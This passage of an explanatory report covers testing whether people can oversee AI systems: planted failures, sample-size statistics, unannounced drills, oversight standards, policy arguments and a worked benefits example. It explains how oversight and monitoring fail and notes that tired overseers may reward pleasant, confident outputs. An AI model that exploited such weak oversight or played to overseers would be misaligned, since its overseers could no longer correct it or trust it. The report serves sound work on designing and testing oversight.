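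Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests some adaptation, but no one has shown that it makes users better at catching dangerous actions.

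Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but a person still needs the attention and knowledge to use them, and no display can make up for a shift that is too long or a job given to the wrong person.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people intend. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability yet, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Training on human preferences won't necessarily produce it, because tired overseers may reward outputs that are merely pleasant and confident.

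Anthropic's experiment raises the harder objection that it may be better to replace the human check on routine commands than to support it. Replacing it is compatible with many of the remedies, since Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgment. The developer of the online shop could let software check each command and use the time saved to review the plan, any change to customers' data and the finished login page.

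## Testing whether oversight works

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows the basic way to test oversight: put a failure in front of overseers and count how many catch it in time. The result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the trial. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists catch the head-scan tool's mistakes could take these steps in order:

1. **State the pass criterion.** For example, radiologists must miss fewer than 5% of the tool's errors, correct the rest before the report leaves the department, and override no more than 1% of correct readings.
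2. **Choose realistic failures.** Use errors the tool has actually made, including subtle ones.
3. **Recruit people like the real overseers.** Include junior staff and people on night shifts.
4. **Plant failures at a realistic rate.** If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, about 2% of the test cases should be wrong.
5. **Measure** what the radiologists catch, what they spoil and how long they take.
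6. **Compare** the result with the tool alone and with radiologists alone, on the same scans.
7. **Repeat the test in operation**, because people may behave differently at work.

A hospital testing its oversight has to set the criterion before it sees the results, or it can pick one that they happen to meet. The criterion also has to measure the right thing. For a level 3 car, one possible criterion is that every driver has their hands on the wheel within 7 seconds of a request to take over. But a driver can hold the wheel without being in control, so a car could pass this test and still be dangerous.

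Past accidents and near misses are the best source of realistic failures for testing oversight. Wiggerich set out to build a test of drivers' engagement during level 2 automated driving around accident-prone situations at the limits of what the car can do. Catching an absurd error, such as an AI scan reader reporting a bleed in a picture of a foot, would show only that someone was looking at the screen.

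Recruiting participants is often the weakest step in testing oversight. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving simulator study with 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Participants could not wear glasses. This would be a poor sample for approving a car that 75-year-olds will drive, and the researchers acknowledge that the group's uniformity limits how far their results apply to other people.

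### The 20-driver test

The car industry has a well-known test of this kind. The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), published by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, covers systems that actively help with steering, braking or both. It allows three ways to give final proof that drivers can control such a system: the judgement of an expert panel, a test with ordinary drivers, or a recommendation from the development team.

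For the test with drivers, the rule is that if 20 out of 20 meet the criterion, the carmaker may infer that at least 85% of all drivers would. Researchers at BMW explain the reasoning in *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021). Suppose only 85% of drivers can cope. The chance that two randomly chosen drivers both cope is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. The chance that 20 in a row cope is:

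0.85²⁰ = 0.039

A perfect score would therefore be unlikely (3.9%) if the true share were 85%, and even less likely if it were lower. Statisticians usually accept a risk of up to 5%, which is what "95% confidence" means here. Nineteen drivers would be enough, since 0.85¹⁹ is 4.6%.

Passing under this rule makes it hard to believe that fewer than 85% of drivers can cope. That figure is a lower bound, and the true share could well be 99%. It could also be 90%, in which case the car would be too difficult for one driver in ten. A good car can also fail, since if 95% of drivers can cope, the chance that all 20 will do so is only 36%.

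If one driver fails, the carmaker needs 30 drivers in total to support the same 85%, and if two fail, it needs 40. It has to choose the number before testing starts. Suppose it tests 20 drivers, sees one failure and then adds ten more, hoping they all cope. Its chance of passing a car that only 85% of drivers can handle rises from 3.9% to 6.6%. The BMW researchers suggest starting with 59 drivers, of whom four may fail.

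The percentage of participants who pass a test can overstate how many people in the wider population would pass. For example, US guidelines on driver distraction require 21 of 24 participants to pass. That is 87.5% of the sample, but it only supports the claim that at least roughly 70% of drivers would pass.

Their advice on tests with several criteria seems too lenient. They suggest treating each criterion as a separate test. With 45 participants and five criteria, the car can pass even if two people fail each criterion. If a different two failed each one, ten of the 45 would have failed at least one criterion and the car would still pass. Where any one failure could cause a crash, the tester should count everyone who fails at least one criterion.

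The test relies on the definition of controllability in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. The standard defines it as the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time, so it describes the driver and the car together. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that this definition assumes an attentive driver and can't apply directly to cars that need no driver. A newer code for automated driving, EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), came out of a project in which more than 750 people tried 70 vehicles.

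### How many failures to plant

If an overseer's true miss rate is m, the chance of it catching n failures in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. A tester can rule out a miss rate of m or higher with 95% confidence if the overseer catches enough failures in a row to bring this chance below 5%, which takes about 3 ÷ m failures.

| To support a miss rate below | Failures needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses | Outputs to check if 2% are wrong (no misses) |
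|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 30 | 40 | 950 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 14,950 |

To meet the hospital's criterion of 5%, the radiologists would therefore have to catch all of 59 planted errors. At a realistic rate of one error in 50 scans, they would have to read 2,950 scans, which would take about 250 hours at 5 minutes each. A criterion of 1% would take about 1,250 hours. Testing also takes longer when the tool is more accurate. If it were wrong only once in 1,000 scans, even the 5% criterion would take about 4,900 hours.

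The hospital could also spend all that time and still fail a good team. Radiologists who miss only 1% of errors have a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 and failing the test. A test that allows one or two misses has to be longer, but it is less likely to fail them.

These numbers assume that each planted failure is an independent trial, which is often untrue because one careless overseer may miss many failures. Suppose one overseer in ten never checks anything and the others catch every error, so the overall miss rate is 10%. If 60 overseers face one failure each, the chance of a perfect score is 0.2%. If six overseers face ten each, the chance is 53%, because a group of six often includes no careless overseer. Sixty failures shown to six people are therefore much weaker evidence than the table suggests.

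The planted failures must also resemble the real ones. If 50 of the 59 are obvious and nine are subtle, catching all nine rules out only a miss rate above 28% for subtle errors. Planted failures also can't test for kinds of failure that no one has thought of.

Very low miss rates are impractical to measure by testing people. The BMW researchers consider studies with more than 100 participants unworkable and recommend expert assessment instead, which can find design faults cheaply but does not measure how often people fail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues discuss a similar problem with safety-critical systems whose required reliability is so high that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could demonstrate it alone. They note that other forms of verification may help. For oversight, one option is to test the parts separately. Engineers can trigger an alarm or a stop button thousands of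 times without a person, and reserve the expensive human trials for testing how well people notice problems and decide what to do.

### When participants expect failures

A smaller test would put errors in half the scans, so it would need only 118 scans to include 59 errors. But this changes how the radiologists behave, because a person who has just found three errors will look harder for a fourth.

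Even a perfectly attentive radiologist should override more readily in such a test than at work. The radiologist in the earlier signal detection example had a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best threshold for overriding gives this radiologist a hit rate of 86% when half the readings are wrong and 24% when 2% are wrong. The radiologist is equally good at telling correct readings from wrong ones in both cases, but the test would make oversight look more than three times as effective as it is at work.

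Many experiments have this problem to some degree, including the Delft takeover study and the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Such studies are still useful for comparing two displays, but they are weaker evidence of how many errors an overseer will catch in routine work.

One solution is to hide the purpose of the test, as Anthropic did. A tester can also run a long stretch without any failure and analyse each person's first failure separately, because everyone is more suspicious afterwards. This gives more accurate results, but if only first failures count, a test with 59 failures needs 59 participants.

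### Measures and how they mislead

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, a working group proposes measuring oversight at several levels. These include the organisation's costs and documentation, the overseers' knowledge and mental workload, the AI's performance with and without oversight, and how quickly and effectively people intervene. Using several measures helps because any one measure can look good when oversight is bad.

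| Measure | How it can mislead | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Someone who flags everything scores 100% | False alarm rate |
| False alarm rate | Someone who flags nothing scores 0% | Hit rate |
| Override rate | A low rate may mean a good system or an inattentive overseer | Catches of planted errors |
| Time to intervene | The average leaves out people who never intervened | Share who intervened in time |
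| Harm prevented | A quiet month may be luck | The same cases without an overseer |
| Workload | A low score may mean that nobody is checking | Hit rate and time per case |
| Situation awareness | People may feel well informed and be wrong | Factual questions about the situation |

The override rate doesn't measure what share of a system's errors people catch, though most systems record it automatically. Suppose radiologists at two hospitals override an AI tool on 5 of every 1,000 readings. At the first hospital, the tool made 5 errors per 1,000 readings and the radiologists caught them all. At the second, it made 50 and they caught 5.

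The average time to intervene can rise when oversight improves. Suppose operators have 15 seconds to respond to an alarm. Eight of ten respond in 4 seconds and two never respond, so the average among those who respond is 4 seconds. A louder alarm gets the other two to respond in 14 seconds. This raises the average to 6 seconds, but it raises the share who respond in time from 80% to 100%, which is the figure that matters. Speed also doesn't measure the quality of a response, since a driver who swerves at once may do worse than one who first looks in the mirror.

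Harm prevented is the measure closest to what the hospital cares about, but it is also the hardest to measure. Nobody sees what would have happened without the overseer, which is why the comparison in step 6 is needed. The tool's own result is easy to get if the software saves each reading before a radiologist can change it. The hospital could get the human-only result by having another group read the same scans without the tool, or by having the same radiologists read them with and without it, some weeks apart. If half of them start with the tool and half without, practice won't favour either arrangement.

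A tester can measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation, hiding the screen and asking questions with known answers, such as which lane is closed or how much insulin the pump has delivered. Frequent pauses may make participants pay more attention than usual, so it is better to pause only a few times, at unpredictable moments.

### Unannounced drills

A laboratory result may not hold under more realistic conditions, as happened with the assistant Daphne-AT. An organisation should therefore keep testing once the system is in use, and unannounced drills are the most direct way to do this.

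In the hospital, software could occasionally add an old scan with a known bleed to a radiologist's list, with a false "no bleed" result from the tool. The case would look ordinary to the radiologist. If they signed a report that repeated the error, the software would withdraw it before it reached anyone's record and tell them they had missed the bleed.

Several precautions make drills safer and more informative:

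- Staff should know that drills happen, but not when.
- They should treat every alarm as real until someone tells them otherwise. If they start to assume that odd cases are drills, the programme has made things worse.
- A drill must not take someone away from a real emergency, so a supervisor needs a way to cancel it.
- Managers should use the results mainly to improve the job. If a miss leads to punishment, colleagues will warn each other when a drill appears.
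- Where a planted failure could hurt someone, as in a moving car, the drill belongs in a simulator or on a closed track.

If ten radiologists each received one planted error a week, the hospital would have 60 results in six weeks. These would describe those ten people fairly well but would be weaker evidence about new colleagues. The drills may also make the radiologists more alert, in which case the results hold only while the drills continue. The hospital could reasonably keep running them for that reason.

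Drills can also test parts of oversight that a single planted error leaves out. A company could phone the person on call at three in the morning and time how long they take to reach a screen. It could also test an operations centre by simulating a surge of requests from driverless cars. Such drills can show whether the time and workload tests done on paper predicted the results correctly.

### What the standards ask for

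TS 8200, the controllability specification that ISO/IEC published in April 2024, has a chapter on verification and validation that covers functional and non-functional testing for controllability as well as retrospective validation. The annexes give examples of how to document the results. Under the specification, a system is controllable if it can show its state to whoever controls it and it accepts and carries out their instructions. The specification recommends that each state last long enough to test and that testers be able to put the system into it through defined operations. It warns that systems based on deep learning may always have unidentified states.

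The specification calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The controller may be a person or another external agent, such as software. A system could therefore pass every controllability test with software triggering the stop function, and the buyer would still not know whether a tired employee would use it.

The draft international standard ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), may cover more of the human side. It extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring, and was open for public comment until 16 February 2026.

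The draft European standard on human oversight for the AI Act is EN 18229-3, which the German standards body published in August as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with public comments due by 7 October 2026. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from February, gives an earlier number. It names EN 18229-1 as the forthcoming standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the May draft of EN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

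The DIN draft has separate clauses on testing for automation bias, the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. This division is useful because each type needs a different test. A provider can use the list now to check its test plan for gaps, but the draft may still change.

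The first final version may also leave some criticism unanswered. To speed up work on the AI Act's standards, the European standards bodies decided that drafts may skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If EN 18229-3 takes this route, the committee may already know about a weakness that a tester finds in it.

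### Checklist or experiment?

Until there is a final standard, organisations have to decide for themselves how to show that they comply with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has been trained. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad outputs.

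A checklist takes little effort, but oversight can fail even when every box is ticked. An item such as "the overseer knows about automation bias" is especially weak, because a warning did not prevent discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. A better test would compare how often overseers miss a problem when the AI gives wrong advice with how often they miss it when they get no advice, as the eye-tracking study of mammography did.

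Experiments are expensive and need people who know how to run them. Their results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues mention software updates and staff changes as possible times to do so. They suggest combining experiments with checklists, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

That trigger seems too weak, because the most dangerous result is a clear "yes" that is wrong. It would be safer to base the decision to run an experiment on the possible harm. A checklist may be enough where a mistake is minor and easy to reverse. A system that could kill someone or wrongly deny them benefits should require an experiment, even if its paperwork looks good.

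Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same overrides. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best possible. Writing down the definition of fairness and the pass criterion before the test makes it harder to justify a choice this way. It also lets a regulator or an affected person see the definition and object to it, though it doesn't settle whether the definition is right.

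Small businesses may be unable to afford any of this testing. The provider could run the large experiment once, with overseers from several kinds of customer, and give every deployer the planted failures it used. A small clinic could then use them to run a few drills with its own staff. Ten or twenty cases would be too few to prove a low miss rate, but if the clinic's only radiologist missed four of the first ten, the clinic would know it had a problem.

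## Deciding whether a person can oversee the system at all

When overseers fail a test, they may need a better screen or more time, or the job may be impossible for any person. An organisation should find out which before it spends money on training, and preferably before it buys the system.

### Five questions

Each of these questions has a yes or no answer for a particular system, task and group of overseers.

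1. Is there time? The plan has to pass the time and workload tests in the worst plausible hour.
2. Is there a sign that a person can recognise? It has to appear before the harm does, and the overseer has to notice it and know what it means.
3. Can they act on it? They need the authority to intervene and an intervention that works.
4. Are they able and free to do so? An exhausted overseer isn't able to, and one whose manager punishes overrides isn't free to.
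5. Does intervening reduce harm on balance? The overseer has to meet the break-even condition, with each kind of mistake weighted by the harm it does.

The second question often needs splitting because it covers several problems with different remedies. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the information is available, whether the overseer can detect it and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. Suppose the CT scanner in the hospital example has a fault that makes the AI tool report false bleeds. The radiologist may never receive the fault warning, may overlook it among 30 other messages, or may read it without realising that it affects the tool.

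A "no" to any one of these questions is enough for oversight to fail. The remote assistant in Austin had the authority to keep the Waymo car waiting, but this didn't help because the assistant misjudged the school bus. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the organisation should treat it as a no until someone has tested it.

A person who can oversee a system now may lose that ability as their skills fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

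### What better design can mend

| Reason for a "no" | What may mend it | When design won't help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | More staff, fewer cases, standing instructions | The harm follows the first sign faster than anyone can react |
| No recognisable sign | Better displays, practice on real errors | Nobody can tell right outputs from wrong ones until the harm is done |
| No way to act | A stop button, permission to override, an undo function | The action takes effect at once and is irreversible |
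| Overseer tired or under pressure | Shorter shifts, separate jobs for user and overseer | The job can only consist of long, uneventful watching |
| Oversight adds more harm than it removes | Alerts, limits on which outputs people may override | The system beats its overseers on every kind of case they can pick out |

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer. Training is the only one that can help with all four of their conditions (knowledge, power, self-control and intentions), so organisations may rely on it too much. No training would have enabled the operator in Tempe, for example, to stop the car in the 0.2 seconds between its alert and the crash.

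### Who has to prove that oversight works?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments have assumed people can oversee these algorithms when they should have to prove it. He examined 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so a token human signature may be enough to avoid the restrictions. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

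Green first objects that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect. London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite mistake with software that assesses defendants before trial, overriding its recommendations to release people. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Telling people to override the software more often would therefore not solve the problem.

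His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory. There is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court has to be able to trust it.

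Oversight can also shift blame away from the people who chose the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's strongest argument holds even if people are excellent overseers. If officers caught every false match, facial recognition would still expand surveillance, and their success would make the system harder to oppose.

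Green therefore wants public agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. Some uses would cross a "red line" and be off limits however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little judgement | Decision needs much judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | People, with the algorithm only if tests show that it helps |
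| Untrustworthy algorithm | People, with the algorithm only if tests show that it helps | People alone |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would test the two together in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would publish the results and seek democratic approval, as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must do before using surveillance technology.

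People working with AI did better on average than people alone in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. This result matters if the alternative is a person without the algorithm, and it could be used to argue that Green is too pessimistic. But it doesn't show that people can catch the algorithm's errors, and the results varied so much between tasks that they support Green's demand for testing.

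Laux (2023) raises a better objection in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. An agency can count deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what a fair decision is, so a written justification may create "illusions of normative certainty". On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, he also said he would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy but accepted that businesses may not be able to wait.

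Accuracy may not be the only reason to involve people. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) also discusses accountability and empathy. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn that the student is caring for siblings, and extend a deadline that software would have enforced. Empathy is a good reason to let people talk to someone who can change a decision. Accountability is a weaker reason if the overseer has no real control. Laux describes the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology. He recalls that people first blamed the pilots for two Boeing crashes, although an automated system had kept pushing the aircraft's nose down.

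On balance, Green is right to put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system, because it can run the tests and will get most of the savings. But the amount of proof should depend on the possible harm, as should the choice between a checklist and an experiment.

### Does the overseer have to understand the system?

*Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (2024), an editorial by Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller in a biotechnology journal, argues that modern AI's complexity and opacity make people less able to understand it and make decisions about it. It concludes that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, although well-chosen interventions can still preserve accountability and safety.

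The second feasibility question is whether people can check the system's output, which may be possible even when they can't understand the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that an overseer doesn't need to follow every internal computation. If an AI designs an enzyme and nobody can explain why the design should work, a laboratory can still test whether it works and whether it poisons cells before anyone uses it. Opacity is a much bigger problem if the AI predicts which patients will relapse within five years, because the overseer can't check the prediction in time to help them.

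The output of general-purpose AI can be hard to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that a person can oversee a narrow tool because they only have to judge whether its score makes sense in the wider context. A general-purpose model also does the analysis. If it summarises 500 pages of evidence, a detective has to read all 500 to find out what it left out, and the summary no longer saves any time. The paper concludes that organisations can't have both the promised level of automation and full human oversight.

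That conclusion is too sweeping, because checking can be much quicker than doing the work. If every sentence of the summary links to a page, the detective can confirm the statements in minutes. But the detective can't use those links to find an alibi that the model omitted. An organisation that claims its staff can oversee such summaries should therefore test them on summaries with deliberate omissions as well as false statements.

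### Does it have to be one person?

Gaube and colleagues present oversight as one layer of a larger system for managing risk, since people can't deal with every risk. In the hospital, for example, a clinical lead can suspend the tool when correcting individual readings isn't enough. As with a second remote assistant, an extra layer helps most if its judgments are independent of the other layers.

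Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of interacting AI agents, which may need limits built in before they run. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent at run time isn't effective enough, Article 14 of the AI Act would require its provider to design for such advance oversight too.

Laux would design the institutions around human overseers on the assumption that the overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows the idea from democratic theory, in which elections and courts make government more trustworthy because they don't rely on officials being good. He proposes six principles: public justification, limited terms for auditors, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, routes for appeal, and transparency.

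Some of these measures conflict. Replacing auditors regularly makes it harder for AI companies to win them over, but each new auditor has to learn how the system works. Requiring two people to confirm a decision may guard against corruption, but Laux says combining judgements usually improves accuracy only in groups of at least three.

Compensation after a failure is also uncertain. A proposed European law on AI liability might have helped, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). A revised product liability law remains, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, in some cases where technical complexity makes this too hard to prove.

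*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that an overseer's expertise depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people the decisions affect. A doctor who gets a confident answer from an AI may not ask the colleague who would have spotted the mistake. This is plausible, and an organisation can easily act on it by giving each overseer someone to call. However, Banks offers a theory and doesn't measure whether such contacts reduce errors.

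Institutions and colleagues can help decide whether to use a system, and they can help correct harm that is still reversible, but they can't help a driver who has half a second to react.

### What to do when the answer is no

| Option | Cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the system's use | People must handle the excluded cases | Cases that someone sorts wrongly |
| Slow it down | Everyone waits longer | Errors that people can't recognise at any speed |
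| Build a safe fallback state | Unnecessary stops | Errors the system makes without detecting any trouble |
| Move people to aggregate review | Good records and staff who can analyse them | Anyone harmed before the review |
| Let another AI filter what people see | A second system to build and test | Errors that both systems miss |
| Do not deploy | The benefits of the system | Faults in the existing process |

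The right choice depends on which question was answered "no". Slowing the system down helps when people have too little time, but not when they have no sign of a problem to recognise. For a very fast system, a fallback may have to work without a person's approval. Laux notes that some aircraft manufacturers let the flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, while others give the pilot the last word.

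When people review outputs only in aggregate, they can no longer step in before an output takes effect, which the EDPS considers the most consequential stage of oversight. If recruitment software wrongly rejects three applicants a day, a monthly review will find the pattern after about 90 wrongful rejections. Waiting is even riskier with AI agents. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake can cascade through several connected systems.

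However, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a well-designed role on the loop may protect people better than a formal role in the loop. For example, someone who signs 400 decisions a day without reading them might do more good by investigating ten of them.

A filter also needs to be checked. *Flow-by-Flow* describes the dilemma that an AI filter can make the same kinds of error as the system it screens, while a human filter uses up the time that filtering was meant to save. People can partly address this by checking a random sample of the cases that the filter lets through. If they find no errors in 300, the error rate among all the cases it lets through is probably below 1%, though a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases.

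Green points out that deciding not to deploy an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping the old process. For example, an agency that wants fewer mistaken benefit claims could simplify the claim form.

### A worked decision

In this invented example, with invented figures, a city wants an AI to stop housing benefit payments to households that no longer qualify. Each month it would flag 600 households, five working days before payment day. In 400 cases a record conflicts with the claim, such as a salary the household didn't declare. The other 200 are "pattern flags", where the household only resembles past cases of fraud. Tests on old cases with known outcomes suggest that 40 of the record conflicts and 80 of the pattern flags would be wrong.

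The city's two caseworkers don't have time to check all 600 cases properly before payment day. A proper check takes 20 minutes, so they would need 200 hours. They have six hours a day for checking, which comes to 60 hours.

**Is there a sign they can recognise?** There is for record conflicts, but not for pattern flags. In a blind trial, caseworkers cleared 90% of the households wrongly flagged for record conflicts and only 5% of those rightly flagged. On pattern flags they cleared half of each group, because they had nothing to check and were guessing.

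**Can they act on it?** Caseworkers can act only in the cases they reach, because the software stops every payment that nobody has cleared. The city changes this so that payments continue until a caseworker decides.

**Are they able and free to do so?** They are not yet, because managers plan to reward caseworkers for the money they save. The city therefore drops the savings target.

**Does intervening reduce harm on balance?** The council first has to say how bad each mistake is. A household that wrongly keeps its benefit costs the city an average of six monthly payments before the annual review. The council judges that wrongly stopping a household's benefit, which could lead to eviction, is as bad as losing 30 payments. The harm from one month's flags, measured in monthly payments, would then be:

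| | AI stops payments alone | Caseworkers check every flag properly | City ignores the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 record conflicts | 1,200 | 228 | 2,160 |
| 200 pattern flags | 2,400 | 1,560 | 720 |

For record conflicts, checking is clearly best. For pattern flags, it is better to ignore the AI, although checking seems to work if the city compares it only with the AI alone, since harm falls from 2,400 to 1,560. When caseworkers guess, the harm is always between the harm from obeying the AI and the harm from ignoring it, so one of those two must be at least as good as checking, whatever weights the council chooses. Obeying the pattern flags would be best only if the council thought a wrongful stop was less bad than losing nine payments.

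The city therefore narrows the system to record conflicts. Checking these still takes 133 hours, and the two caseworkers have only 60. Spreading the work over the whole month would give them 240 hours, but the 342 households whose benefit they rightly stop would each receive one more payment first, raising the harm from 228 to 570. Borrowing four trained colleagues for one week a month would bring the total to 180 hours and avoid the delay. The extra 73 hours would cost far less than 342 housing payments, so the city should do this if it can find the staff. If it can't, the slower version is still better than letting the AI act alone or ignoring the flags.

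Even with enough staff, four households a month would wrongly lose their benefit if caseworkers caught 90% of the wrong flags, as they did in the trial. If they caught only 70% in routine work, 12 households would. The city needs a quick appeal for these households, with emergency payments while they wait, and a separate team to recheck a sample of the stopped cases. Before the launch, the council should publish the trial results, vote on the plan and set a minimum catch rate for planted errors. If caseworkers fall below that rate, the city will switch the system off.
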